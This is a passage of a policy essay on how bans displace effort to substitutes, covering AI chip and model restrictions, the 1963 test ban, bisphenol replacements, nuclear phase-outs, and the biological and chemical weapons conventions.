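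A falling share doesn't measure how much of the lost supply those rivals replaced. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought 950 chips from Nvidia and 50 from Huawei. If the controls cut Nvidia's sales to zero and Huawei sells 300, Huawei has the whole market, but buyers get less than a third of the chips they wanted. Huawei's new sales replace 250 of the lost 950, a displaced share of about 26%. If Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, the displaced share is even lower when measured in computing power.

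These numbers are invented, but Huawei's chip production was limited. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. It used Huawei's to run the model, which is an easier task.

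The controls aren't the only reason for the shift to Chinese suppliers. China set up a large national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. In January 2026 the United States opened a way for Nvidia to sell its stronger H200 to China, but Reuters reported that Chinese officials at first told companies to buy it only when necessary. Once a government decides it can't rely on a foreign supplier, lifting the ban may not bring the demand back.

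### Restricted access to models

A government or company can also restrict access to finished models, and the nearest substitute is often an open-weight one. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China from using its models through its programming interface. Alibaba and Zhipu, two Chinese AI companies, immediately offered to help those developers switch to their own models. The offers show that rivals expected demand to move, but they don't show how many customers accepted or how many reached OpenAI's models another way.

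American regulators have also struggled with open models as a substitute for closed ones. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published controls on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers needed to run a copy). It exempted models with public weights because anyone could already download them. The department withdrew the wider rule containing these controls in May, before most of it took effect, so nobody learned whether it would have moved users to open models.

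Ivanov found that the best open-weight models were gaining 13.3 points a year. At that rate, if such a restriction cut a buyer off from a closed model that was 10 points ahead, it might matter for about nine months, until an equally capable open model arrived. A perplexity cap that bound only the leading closed companies, and slowed them to 6.9 points a year, would let open-weight developers close a 10-point gap in about 19 months. Most of that narrowing would be ordinary catching up, and it could take longer if open-weight developers rely on copying the leaders. Stopping developers from publishing weights would remove the substitute, but only for future models in participating countries.

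### Counting work unless it is exempted

Limits on loss, training runs and chips each restrict a specific thing, so companies can move to whatever the rule leaves out. Under Westover and Sheffield's design, a company's work instead counts as capabilities research unless it falls under an exemption, for example for safety research. A new training method is therefore restricted from the day someone invents it.

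Suppose a company uses 40 units of computing power for pretraining, 40 for reinforcement learning and 20 for safety. If a rule limits pretraining to 10 units and leaves everything else unrestricted, the company can move the other 30 to reinforcement learning and still use 80 to make its models more capable. Under the reversed rule, which caps capabilities research at 20 units, pretraining, reinforcement learning and any third method have to share those 20. The company can use the other 80 only for exempt work.

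The company would then have a reason to stretch the exemptions. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but it also makes it a better product. If the company spent a tenth of the freed 60 units on capabilities research and labelled it safety work, its capabilities research would rise from 20 to 26 units. That is far less than the 80 units under the narrower rule, but an inspector would have to understand each project well enough to notice the mislabelling. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies. To detect mislabelled research, those evaluators would need access to research plans as well as models.

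Anthropic may soon provide a small test of where freed effort goes. 机器之心 reports that the company has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to concentrate on alignment research and on protecting its model weights from theft. Under a rule like Westover and Sheffield's, Anthropic would have to show that the staff and chips had moved to that work rather than to more reinforcement learning for its existing models.

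The design closes gaps within a company more effectively than gaps between companies. It doesn't bind a developer who never agreed to it, and it doesn't stop a company from getting more out of 20 units of computing power each year as methods improve. The company also keeps its chips, so it could return them to capabilities research and produce a sudden burst of progress, as Larsen and colleagues point out about moving computing power away from that research.

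## Is the substitute more dangerous than what was banned?

When a ban moves effort to a substitute, total harm can fall, stay about the same or rise. *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), by the American policy scholars John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, sets out a way to compare the two dangers. It distinguishes the target risk, which a policy aims to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the policy creates or increases. A countervailing risk may be the same kind of harm as the target risk or a different kind, and it may fall on the same people or on others.

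| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Risk offset: a factory replaces one cancer-causing solvent with another, and the same workers breathe it | Risk transfer: a town sends its sewage down a different river |
| **Different kind of harm** | Risk substitution: a drug eases a patient's arthritis but damages the stomach | Risk transformation: farmers replace DDT, which harms birds, with a pesticide that poisons farm workers |

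A risk offset is the easiest to judge because the two harms are in the same units. To judge a risk transformation, a government has to decide how much harm to farm workers would outweigh the benefit to birds, and measurement alone can't settle that.

Environmentalists have been wary of this kind of analysis. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the book, reports their fear that centring environmental policy on risk analysis makes it harder to regulate at all. The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz argued in 2002 that analysts tend to look for a rule's harmful side effects and overlook its helpful ones. For example, a limit on carbon emissions that closes a coal plant also removes soot from the air.

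Nobody knows how often a ban leads to a worse substitute. In *Redistributing Risk* (1985), Whipple collected warnings about such cases but thought that many safety rules, perhaps most, caused no obvious shift in risk. The cases below show that all three outcomes happen, but not how common each is.

### Nuclear tests move underground

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. President John F. Kennedy had sought a complete ban, but according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, the two sides couldn't agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, so they left underground tests legal.

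The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997) lists tests by year and type. These are the American and Soviet totals, with the few underwater tests counted as atmospheric.

| Period | Atmospheric tests | Underground tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1963 | 436 | 134 |
| 1964–1992 | 0 | 1,177 |

The United States and the Soviet Union tested more often after the treaty than before it, about 41 times a year instead of 30. The United States had already begun moving its tests underground, where it carried out 57 of its 96 tests in 1962. The Soviet Union changed more abruptly, with only two underground explosions by the end of 1963 and 494 afterwards.

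Radioactive fallout fell steeply. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (UNSCEAR, 2000), a report by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, gives how much strontium-90, a radioactive substance that gets into food and collects in bones, settled on the Earth's surface each year. The figures are in petabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity.

| Year | Strontium-90 deposited |
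|---|---|
| 1962 | 63 |
| 1963 | 108 |
| 1964 | 77 |
| 1965 | 42 |
| 1966 | 20 |
| 1967 | 10 |

The decline took several years because debris from large explosions stayed in the upper atmosphere for more than a year on average. By 1983 the annual figure was 0.5, the lowest since a US government laboratory began monitoring fallout worldwide in the late 1950s, according to *Worldwide deposition of /sup 90/Sr through 1983*. UNSCEAR estimates that the average person's dose from atmospheric tests fell from 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, about 5% of the dose from natural sources, to less than 0.006 a year in the 1990s. In Scotland, strontium-90 and caesium-137 in cows' milk fell from 1966 until they were hard to detect in 1980, which the Scottish Government's *Key Scottish Environment Statistics 2009* (2009) attributes to the treaty.

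The treaty probably didn't cause the whole drop in fallout from 1963, because the two countries had tested exceptionally heavily in 1961 and 1962. A fairer comparison is with 1957 to 1959, when between 24 and 46 petabecquerels settled each year. If testing in the air had returned to that pace, fallout in 1967 might have been two to four times what it was.

Some fallout continued because France and China didn't sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and from 1968 Chinese tests were the main source of new fallout in the northern hemisphere. These tests were part of the two countries' own programmes, not American or Soviet work displaced by the treaty.

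Underground tests also did some harm. UNSCEAR cites reports that 32 of them in Nevada leaked enough to contaminate land beyond the test site. Plutonium from another test travelled 1.3 kilometres through groundwater beneath the desert within 30 years, although scientists had expected it to stay in place. But burying an explosion usually contains most of its debris. Underground tests were also much smaller, averaging about 0.05 megatons worldwide, compared with about 0.8 for atmospheric tests.

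Weapons development continued because underground tests can provide most of the same information as tests in the air. The purposes of American tests included refining new designs and measuring the power of an explosion (NTI, 2023). The United States used underground tests to develop warheads, including those for its multiple-warhead missiles.

The treaty therefore greatly reduced harm from fallout but did little to limit the spread of more advanced warheads. By the sum given earlier, harm from fallout fell even though the displaced share was about 1, because underground tests released so little of it. But an underground test contributed almost as much to the spread of advanced warheads as an atmospheric one. The treaty may even have delayed a ban on all tests, since people who no longer feared fallout in their children's milk had less reason to demand one.

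### The comprehensive treaty of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, also prohibits underground explosions. It has never entered into force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States as having signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's 187 signatories still have a legal duty to respect its central purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*.

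Governments have mostly behaved as if the treaty were in force. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025) counts more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature and ten since. India and Pakistan carried out four of those in 1998, and North Korea carried out the other six, the last in September 2017.

That restraint is now under strain. In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to resume testing on an "equal basis" with China and Russia, though it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. In February 2026 American officials accused Russia of secret low-yield tests and China of a hidden explosion on 22 June 2020. Both countries deny testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

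The treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged Chinese test, but they were too weak for it to identify the cause. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that the treaty organisation can't send inspectors until the treaty enters into force. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. The agency responsible announced the explosion the same day (NNSA, 2026).

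### One bisphenol for another

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard clear plastic, the linings of food cans and the coating on paper receipts. It can act like the hormone oestrogen, and small amounts get into food. The European Union banned it from baby bottles in 2011 and restricted it in receipt paper from 2020. Many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S (BPS) or bisphenol F (BPF), whose molecules closely resemble BPA's, and could then label their products "BPA-free".

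In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 laboratory and animal studies of the BPA substitutes BPF and BPS. Both acted on hormones in much the same way as BPA. On average, BPF was 1.07 times as strong as BPA in tests of oestrogen-like activity, and BPS was 0.32 times as strong. Results for BPF varied so much between studies that it could be weaker or stronger than BPA.

If oestrogen-like activity were the only harm and people absorbed as much of the substitute as they had of BPA, switching completely to BPS would cut the harm by about two thirds, and switching to BPF would raise it by 7%. But BPS may do other damage. In the late 1990s, the geneticist Patricia Hunt discovered that BPA from damaged plastic cages was disrupting egg development in laboratory mice. Twenty years later, her team traced a similar problem to BPS from a newer kind of cage. In follow-up experiments, several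 replacement bisphenols disturbed the production of eggs and sperm.

Scientists also disagree about how harmful BPA itself is. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the amount it considers safe to consume each day by a factor of 20,000, mainly because of effects on immune cells in mice. Germany's risk assessment institute proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than the new European one. Because of this disagreement, nobody can calculate the net effect of replacing BPA. The evidence is consistent with a modest improvement or none, and it is too weak to rule out a small increase in harm.

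Similarly, Whipple cites William Havender's observation that the leading alternatives to the pesticide EDB might be no safer, and that scientists had studied them less. A company that has to replace a chemical quickly will usually look for one that works in the same machines and products. That favours chemically similar substitutes, which are also likely to affect the body in similar ways.

For this reason, some scientists and regulators want to restrict whole classes of chemicals. A manufacturer would then have to show that a particular bisphenol is safe before using it, and regulators would no longer need to spend years proving each new one harmful. The European Chemicals Agency examined 148 bisphenols as a group and in 2022 recommended restricting more than 30 of them. The EU later banned BPA in food packaging, along with other bisphenols it has classified as hazardous.

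One objection to banning a whole class of chemicals is that some may be less harmful than others. In 2017, the biologist Ana Soto and colleagues reported finding no oestrogen-like activity in tests of tetramethyl bisphenol F, a relative of BPA used to make linings for food cans. A ban on every bisphenol would remove that option and might push manufacturers towards an unrelated chemical that nobody has tested. Exempting chemicals that pass the same tests would avoid this, although a chemical that passes could still cause other kinds of harm.

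### Germany closes its reactors

After the March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what replaced the reactors.

Jarvis and colleagues used hourly records of plant operations and machine learning to predict how German power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They compared predictions with and without the closures and found that coal plants and net electricity imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They then estimated how much pollution the extra burning caused and how many people that pollution killed.

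The 2019 version of Jarvis and colleagues' study put the cost of Germany's nuclear closures at about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of this came from an estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). Even the largest estimates of what Germany saved in accident risk and waste disposal were far smaller. The 2022 version lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

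The result is so lopsided because coal causes far more deaths than nuclear power per unit of electricity. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* that air pollution from European coal plants caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour, compared with about 0.05 from nuclear plants in normal operation. With those figures, closing reactors causes more deaths than it prevents if coal replaces more than 0.2% of their output. If the true figure for nuclear power, with accidents included, were 100 times higher, that threshold would still be only about a fifth of their output.

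Critics can question the comparison in several ways:

- **Some reactors would have closed anyway.** Under a law of 2002, Germany already planned to close all its reactors by about 2022. The government extended their lives only in late 2010, a few months before Fukushima. Compared with the older plan, the 2011 decision brought closures forward and cost fewer lives in total. Two of the eight reactors had also been out of service for most of the time since 2007.
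- **Wind and solar power might have grown more slowly.** If the closures led the government to support more renewable energy, then wind and solar farms replaced some of the nuclear output, and the estimate is too high. But Germany had subsidised them heavily since 2000, so many of the new ones would probably have been built regardless, and with the reactors still running they could have replaced coal.
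- **The deaths are statistical.** No death certificate names a power plant. The number depends on studies of how death rates change with pollution, and a different assumption about small increases in pollution would change it considerably.

These objections could greatly reduce the estimate without reversing its sign. The sign would reverse only if coal had replaced almost none of the lost nuclear power, or if a serious accident were far more likely than most experts believe.

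### Japan's electricity bills

Japan's reactors also stopped after the accident, and power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that when electricity became more expensive, people heated their homes less, and some died in very cold weather as a result.

Electricity prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power, so the economists could compare how use changed across regions and then estimate how much more dangerous cold weather became. They attributed at least 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. Those cities have 28% of Japan's population, so if the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

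In a summary of the study, Neidell and colleagues attribute 1,232 deaths to the evacuation after the Fukushima accident and cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation. The 2019 paper concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. The abstract of the final paper, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, omits that claim and presents the avoided deaths as a previously unexplored health benefit of nuclear power.

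Dropping the claim was sensible, because closing reactors couldn't save people who had already died in the evacuation. The closures could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths they caused should be compared with the deaths those accidents would have caused. That number is much harder to estimate. It could be close to zero in most years but very large in a year with a serious accident.

The study's counterfactual is also uncertain. Fuel prices and a weaker yen raised the cost of electricity in these years, and would have raised it somewhat even with the reactors running. The government also urged people to save power, so some households may have turned down their heating for that reason rather than because of price. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later linked the official energy-saving targets to more deaths in hot weather. That finding supports the idea that using less electricity can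 kill, but makes it harder to say how many of the deaths were due to prices.

However, the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, which were the main harm in Germany. Some reactors would have had to stop for safety checks after such an accident, whatever the government's policy. A government could have avoided only the closures that lasted for years after the checks could have been finished.

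### What separates the cases

Critics of selective bans warn that an unfamiliar substitute may be more dangerous because it has less oversight. The bisphenol substitutes fit that warning, but Germany's switch from nuclear power to coal doesn't. Coal was the most familiar of these substitutes and did the most harm. Engineers had also set off nuclear explosions underground for years before the 1963 test ban, and moving tests underground greatly reduced fallout. Familiarity made both results easier to predict, but it didn't determine whether the substitute was safer.

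A government could have made those predictions only if someone had measured the substitute's harm. By 1963 scientists were tracking fallout in air and rain around the world, so they could compare the two kinds of test before the treaty and check the result afterwards. Researchers had published estimates of deaths from coal four years before Germany closed its first eight reactors. Most of the important studies of BPS came after it was in shops. Similarly, companies know how to use reinforcement learning, which Kaplan fears may be a more dangerous path than pretraining, but nobody has measured how much risk it adds for a given gain in capability.

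Good measurements only help if people with influence act on them, and whether they do depends partly on who is harmed. Fallout reached everyone, including the families of the people negotiating the treaty, while leaks from underground tests mostly affected people near a few remote sites. In Germany, the people who died from coal smoke were scattered across the country and its neighbours, and none of them could know that a reactor closure had caused their deaths. A nuclear accident, by contrast, would have had a known date and place and a list of evacuated towns. Jarvis and colleagues suspect that biases of this kind influenced the decision to close the reactors, and want governments to tell the public more about the health effects of air pollution.

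## Do comprehensive bans work better than partial ones?

A ban that covers every substitute leaves developers no legal alternative, but it reduces harm only if governments can enforce it. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons are good tests of this because both prohibit a whole class of weapons, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Until the late 1960s, diplomats treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. In November 1969 the United States unexpectedly ended its offensive biological weapons programme, and Britain wanted a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. Leitenberg (2014) notes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the text it then negotiated with the United States left out the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

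The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. A state may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but not tonnes of it to fill bombs. Because the rule depends on purpose, it also covers germs that nobody has created yet.

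Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a breach of the convention, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector had the right to enter the site. Diplomats later spent years drafting rules for inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it would put defence and business secrets at risk without catching cheats.

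### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding its own biological weapons programme, which FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran some of them, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, ran others. At least seven or eight plants were on standby for a major war, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of germs within a year.

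The Soviet program achieved less than it had aimed for. By 1990 its scientists had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them, but the stockpile still contained no genetically modified strains. The delivery systems could reach Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the continental United States.

Western governments got detailed evidence only in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and agreed to let foreigners visit the military laboratories, but talks on the visits broke down in 1996. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

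### Whether the treaty encouraged the programme

According to Leitenberg, Soviet leaders approved the expansion at the end of 1971, just as the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty's text. The treaty could have made cheating more attractive, because a secret weapon may be most valuable when rivals have given up theirs and stopped preparing defenses against it.

But the programme was already more than 40 years old. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces it to a secret decree of 1928 and dates the decision to expand it to sometime between 1969 and 1971. He looks for its causes in the threats Soviet leaders perceived, the way the country acquired weapons and the poor state of its biology, none of which depended on a treaty. Soviet biologists had fallen behind in genetic engineering, and some sought military support to bring the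 new methods into the country.

American deception could have been another cause. After November 1969 and until mid-1971, American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. A Soviet leader who believed this would have thought the treaty was a sham. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception didn't affect the decision. The Soviet documents he cites don't mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. Zilinskas reports that all the documents from the time remain classified, so any account of the motive is uncertain.

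The treaty probably failed to stop an expansion that Soviet leaders wanted anyway. It may also have led them to hide the work better, since Biopreparat's civilian status was useful mainly as a disguise. There is no sign that the ban drew Soviet effort into biological weapons from another field. The American government destroyed its stockpile and converted its facilities, and part of the main laboratory at Fort Detrick became a centre for cancer research. This shifted work to something safer, but it followed from the American decision of 1969, not from the treaty.

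Most countries seem to have obeyed the Biological Weapons Convention, yet much of the world's work on biological weapons may have continued. If 99 of 100 signatories obey a ban, but the other would have done half of all the banned work, their compliance stops only half of that work.

Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, sees a century-long pattern in which the United States follows treaties to the letter while its adversaries "simply ignore them when they are inconvenient". The Soviet germ programme is strong evidence for that view, but the record on chemical weapons is more mixed.

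### A rule about purpose and a list of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. A water company may own tonnes of chlorine, but an army may not put it into shells. As with germ weapons, a state can't get around the rule by inventing a new poison.

Inspectors can't check what every owner of a chemical intends to do with it. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which companies and governments use to determine what to declare and inspectors use to determine what to look for.

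| Chemicals | Peaceful uses | Example | Routine checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Almost none | Sarin, a nerve agent | Strict limits on quantity, declarations and inspections |
| Schedule 2 | Some, usually on a small scale | Certain ingredients of nerve agents | Declarations and inspections above set quantities |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale industry | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Declarations, and some inspections of larger plants |
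| Unlisted | Varies | Chlorine, used to purify water | No checks aimed at the particular chemical |

The legal ban is comprehensive, but routine inspections focus on listed poisons, so a state that wants to cheat has a reason to choose unlisted ones.

Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of it under inspection. Russia had the largest stockpile, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished in 2017. The United States finished six years later, 11 years after the final deadline, which doesn't fit Dodge's contrast between American obedience and foreign neglect. These figures exclude any weapons that states didn't declare.

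### Novichok and chlorine

From the 1970s, Soviet chemists secretly developed a family of nerve agents now known as Novichok. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, helped reveal it in September 1992, just after negotiators finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's lists of chemicals didn't include these agents, and according to Mirzayanov, that was part of their appeal. But work on the agents began about two decades before the convention, so the lists can't have caused most of that work.

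In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died months later after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In November 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the treaty's lists since it took effect.

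The lists were soon out of date again. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW found that it resembled agents added the year before but wasn't itself on the list. Using it as a weapon was still illegal because of the general-purpose criterion. A treaty that banned only listed chemicals would have left a legal gap both times.

A state can still use chemical weapons after giving up the ones it declared, as Syria did. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's estimate. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on towns they were fighting over. Chlorine is easy to buy and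 is not on any of the convention's lists of controlled chemicals.

The chlorine attacks were a form of displacement inside a comprehensive ban. Chlorine was usually less deadly than the sarin it replaced. A chlorine attack on Douma in 2018 killed 43 people, many fewer than the 2013 sarin attack. But Syria hadn't given up all its chemical weapons, and investigators also held its government responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people.

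The Chemical Weapons Convention has done more to remove weapons than the Biological Weapons Convention, likely in part because it has inspections and because armies had less use for the weapons they gave up. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe chemical weapons as a niche capability that a few specialised units used for narrow missions. Inspecting those units revealed little about the rest of an army. Chemical companies had more to lose from inspections and pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets.

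### When inspection is too revealing

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a general explanation of why states seldom accept enough inspection for a broad ban. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn where its guards stand and which of its other weapons don't work. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side could use what it learns to win a war.

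Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If the value of future benefits hardly falls with time, the state has no reason to cheat secretly when:

[p + q(1 − p)] × V ≥ pG − C

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and q is the chance that the rival detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. V is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the rival could offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if it were caught, and C is the cost of trying.

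Coe and Vaynman infer that a country capable of building nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring under a limit of zero than one of 100. One secret bomb matters much more when nobody else expects the country to have any. Suppose p is 10%, C is 1, and the gain from cheating is 50 under a cap and 100 under a total ban.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Savings from the deal | Chance of detection needed in each period |
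|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 50 | 20 | 11% |
| Total ban | 100 | 20 | 39% |
| Total ban that saves twice as much | 100 | 40 | 14% |

These numbers are invented, but the last row illustrates that a total ban may also save both sides more money and spare them more danger, which gives them more to lose if it collapses. A broader ban is harder to enforce only if it raises the temptation to cheat more than it raises the value of the deal.

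A state can accept only as much inspection as its own security allows. If it could safely accept enough for a 25% chance of detection, the cap in the table and the more valuable ban would be possible, but the ban in the middle row would not, even if both sides sincerely wanted it.

In the model, a successful cheater's new weapon immediately becomes known, because the cheater wants to bargain with it. But the leaders of the Soviet germ programme hid and denied their weapons for years. Against a state willing to keep a finished weapon secret, detection would have to be better than the formula suggests.

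### Three cases of the trade-off

Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by the time the United States invaded in 2003, but it had obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this. Coe and Vaynman attribute much of the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also protected him, and the palaces that inspectors wanted to search were his homes. His fear was reasonable, because the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow him.

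The same trade-off helps explain why the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships but not other weapons. Shipyards took years to build a battleship in the open, so spies and newspapers could report any serious violation. Aircraft factories, by contrast, could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Conscription let France expand its forces rapidly, and British officials regarded any German man of military age as a potential soldier. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, whom Britain refused to admit, partly because they would have discovered how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

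Careful design can sometimes reduce the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two countries settled on narrower inspections for the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The inspectors could miss some violations, but both governments thought they would catch enough.

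Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all military spending over the past two centuries. Their evidence for the trade-off comes largely from officials' statements. But officials who oppose a treaty for other reasons can use secrecy as an excuse, and Gorbachev's advisers came to suspect that the Soviet military was doing so.

### Which broad bans are possible

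A broader ban can sometimes be easier to check. Coe and Vaynman mention a ban on all motor vehicles. Any vehicle factory would then be a violation, so spies could detect one without learning whether it made civilian or military vehicles. But people would have to give up cars and lorries. Joy made a similar point about laboratory machines. Banning more weapons tends to require more inspection, while also banning the civilian technology that resembles them can reduce the inspection needed but harms everyone who uses that technology.

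Vaynman and Volpe test a related idea on 24 military technologies. They look at how easily an outsider can tell each technology's military use from its civilian use, and how widely armies and businesses use it.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since the 1970s | Limits that satellites, spies or restricted inspections can check, as with warships |
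| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Limits with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear material | A "dead zone", as with cyber weapons and drones |

They place modern biotechnology in the dead zone too, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and inspections would expose a large industry's secrets. The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count as support for their theory because nobody can verify compliance. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since either the absence of a treaty or a treaty without inspectors would support it.

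A technology can also move from one group to another. In 1967 the United States was confident that it could tell a peaceful Soviet satellite from a nuclear weapon in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty banned such weapons without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. A broad ban may therefore be enforceable for only a limited time, as Barnett argues about AI chips.

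### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

States also have to agree on a ban before they can enforce it. In November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported broad support for binding rules. The legal news site Jurist more cautiously describes those states as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one.

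The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text weakened over a week. At the start of the week, a majority supported negotiations on a binding treaty by 2028. On the last night, they accepted "an instrument" that might contain both binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m., the draft still told states to "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

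The final mandate gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. States will decide only after that whether it should be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Switzerland, whose ambassador led the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion.

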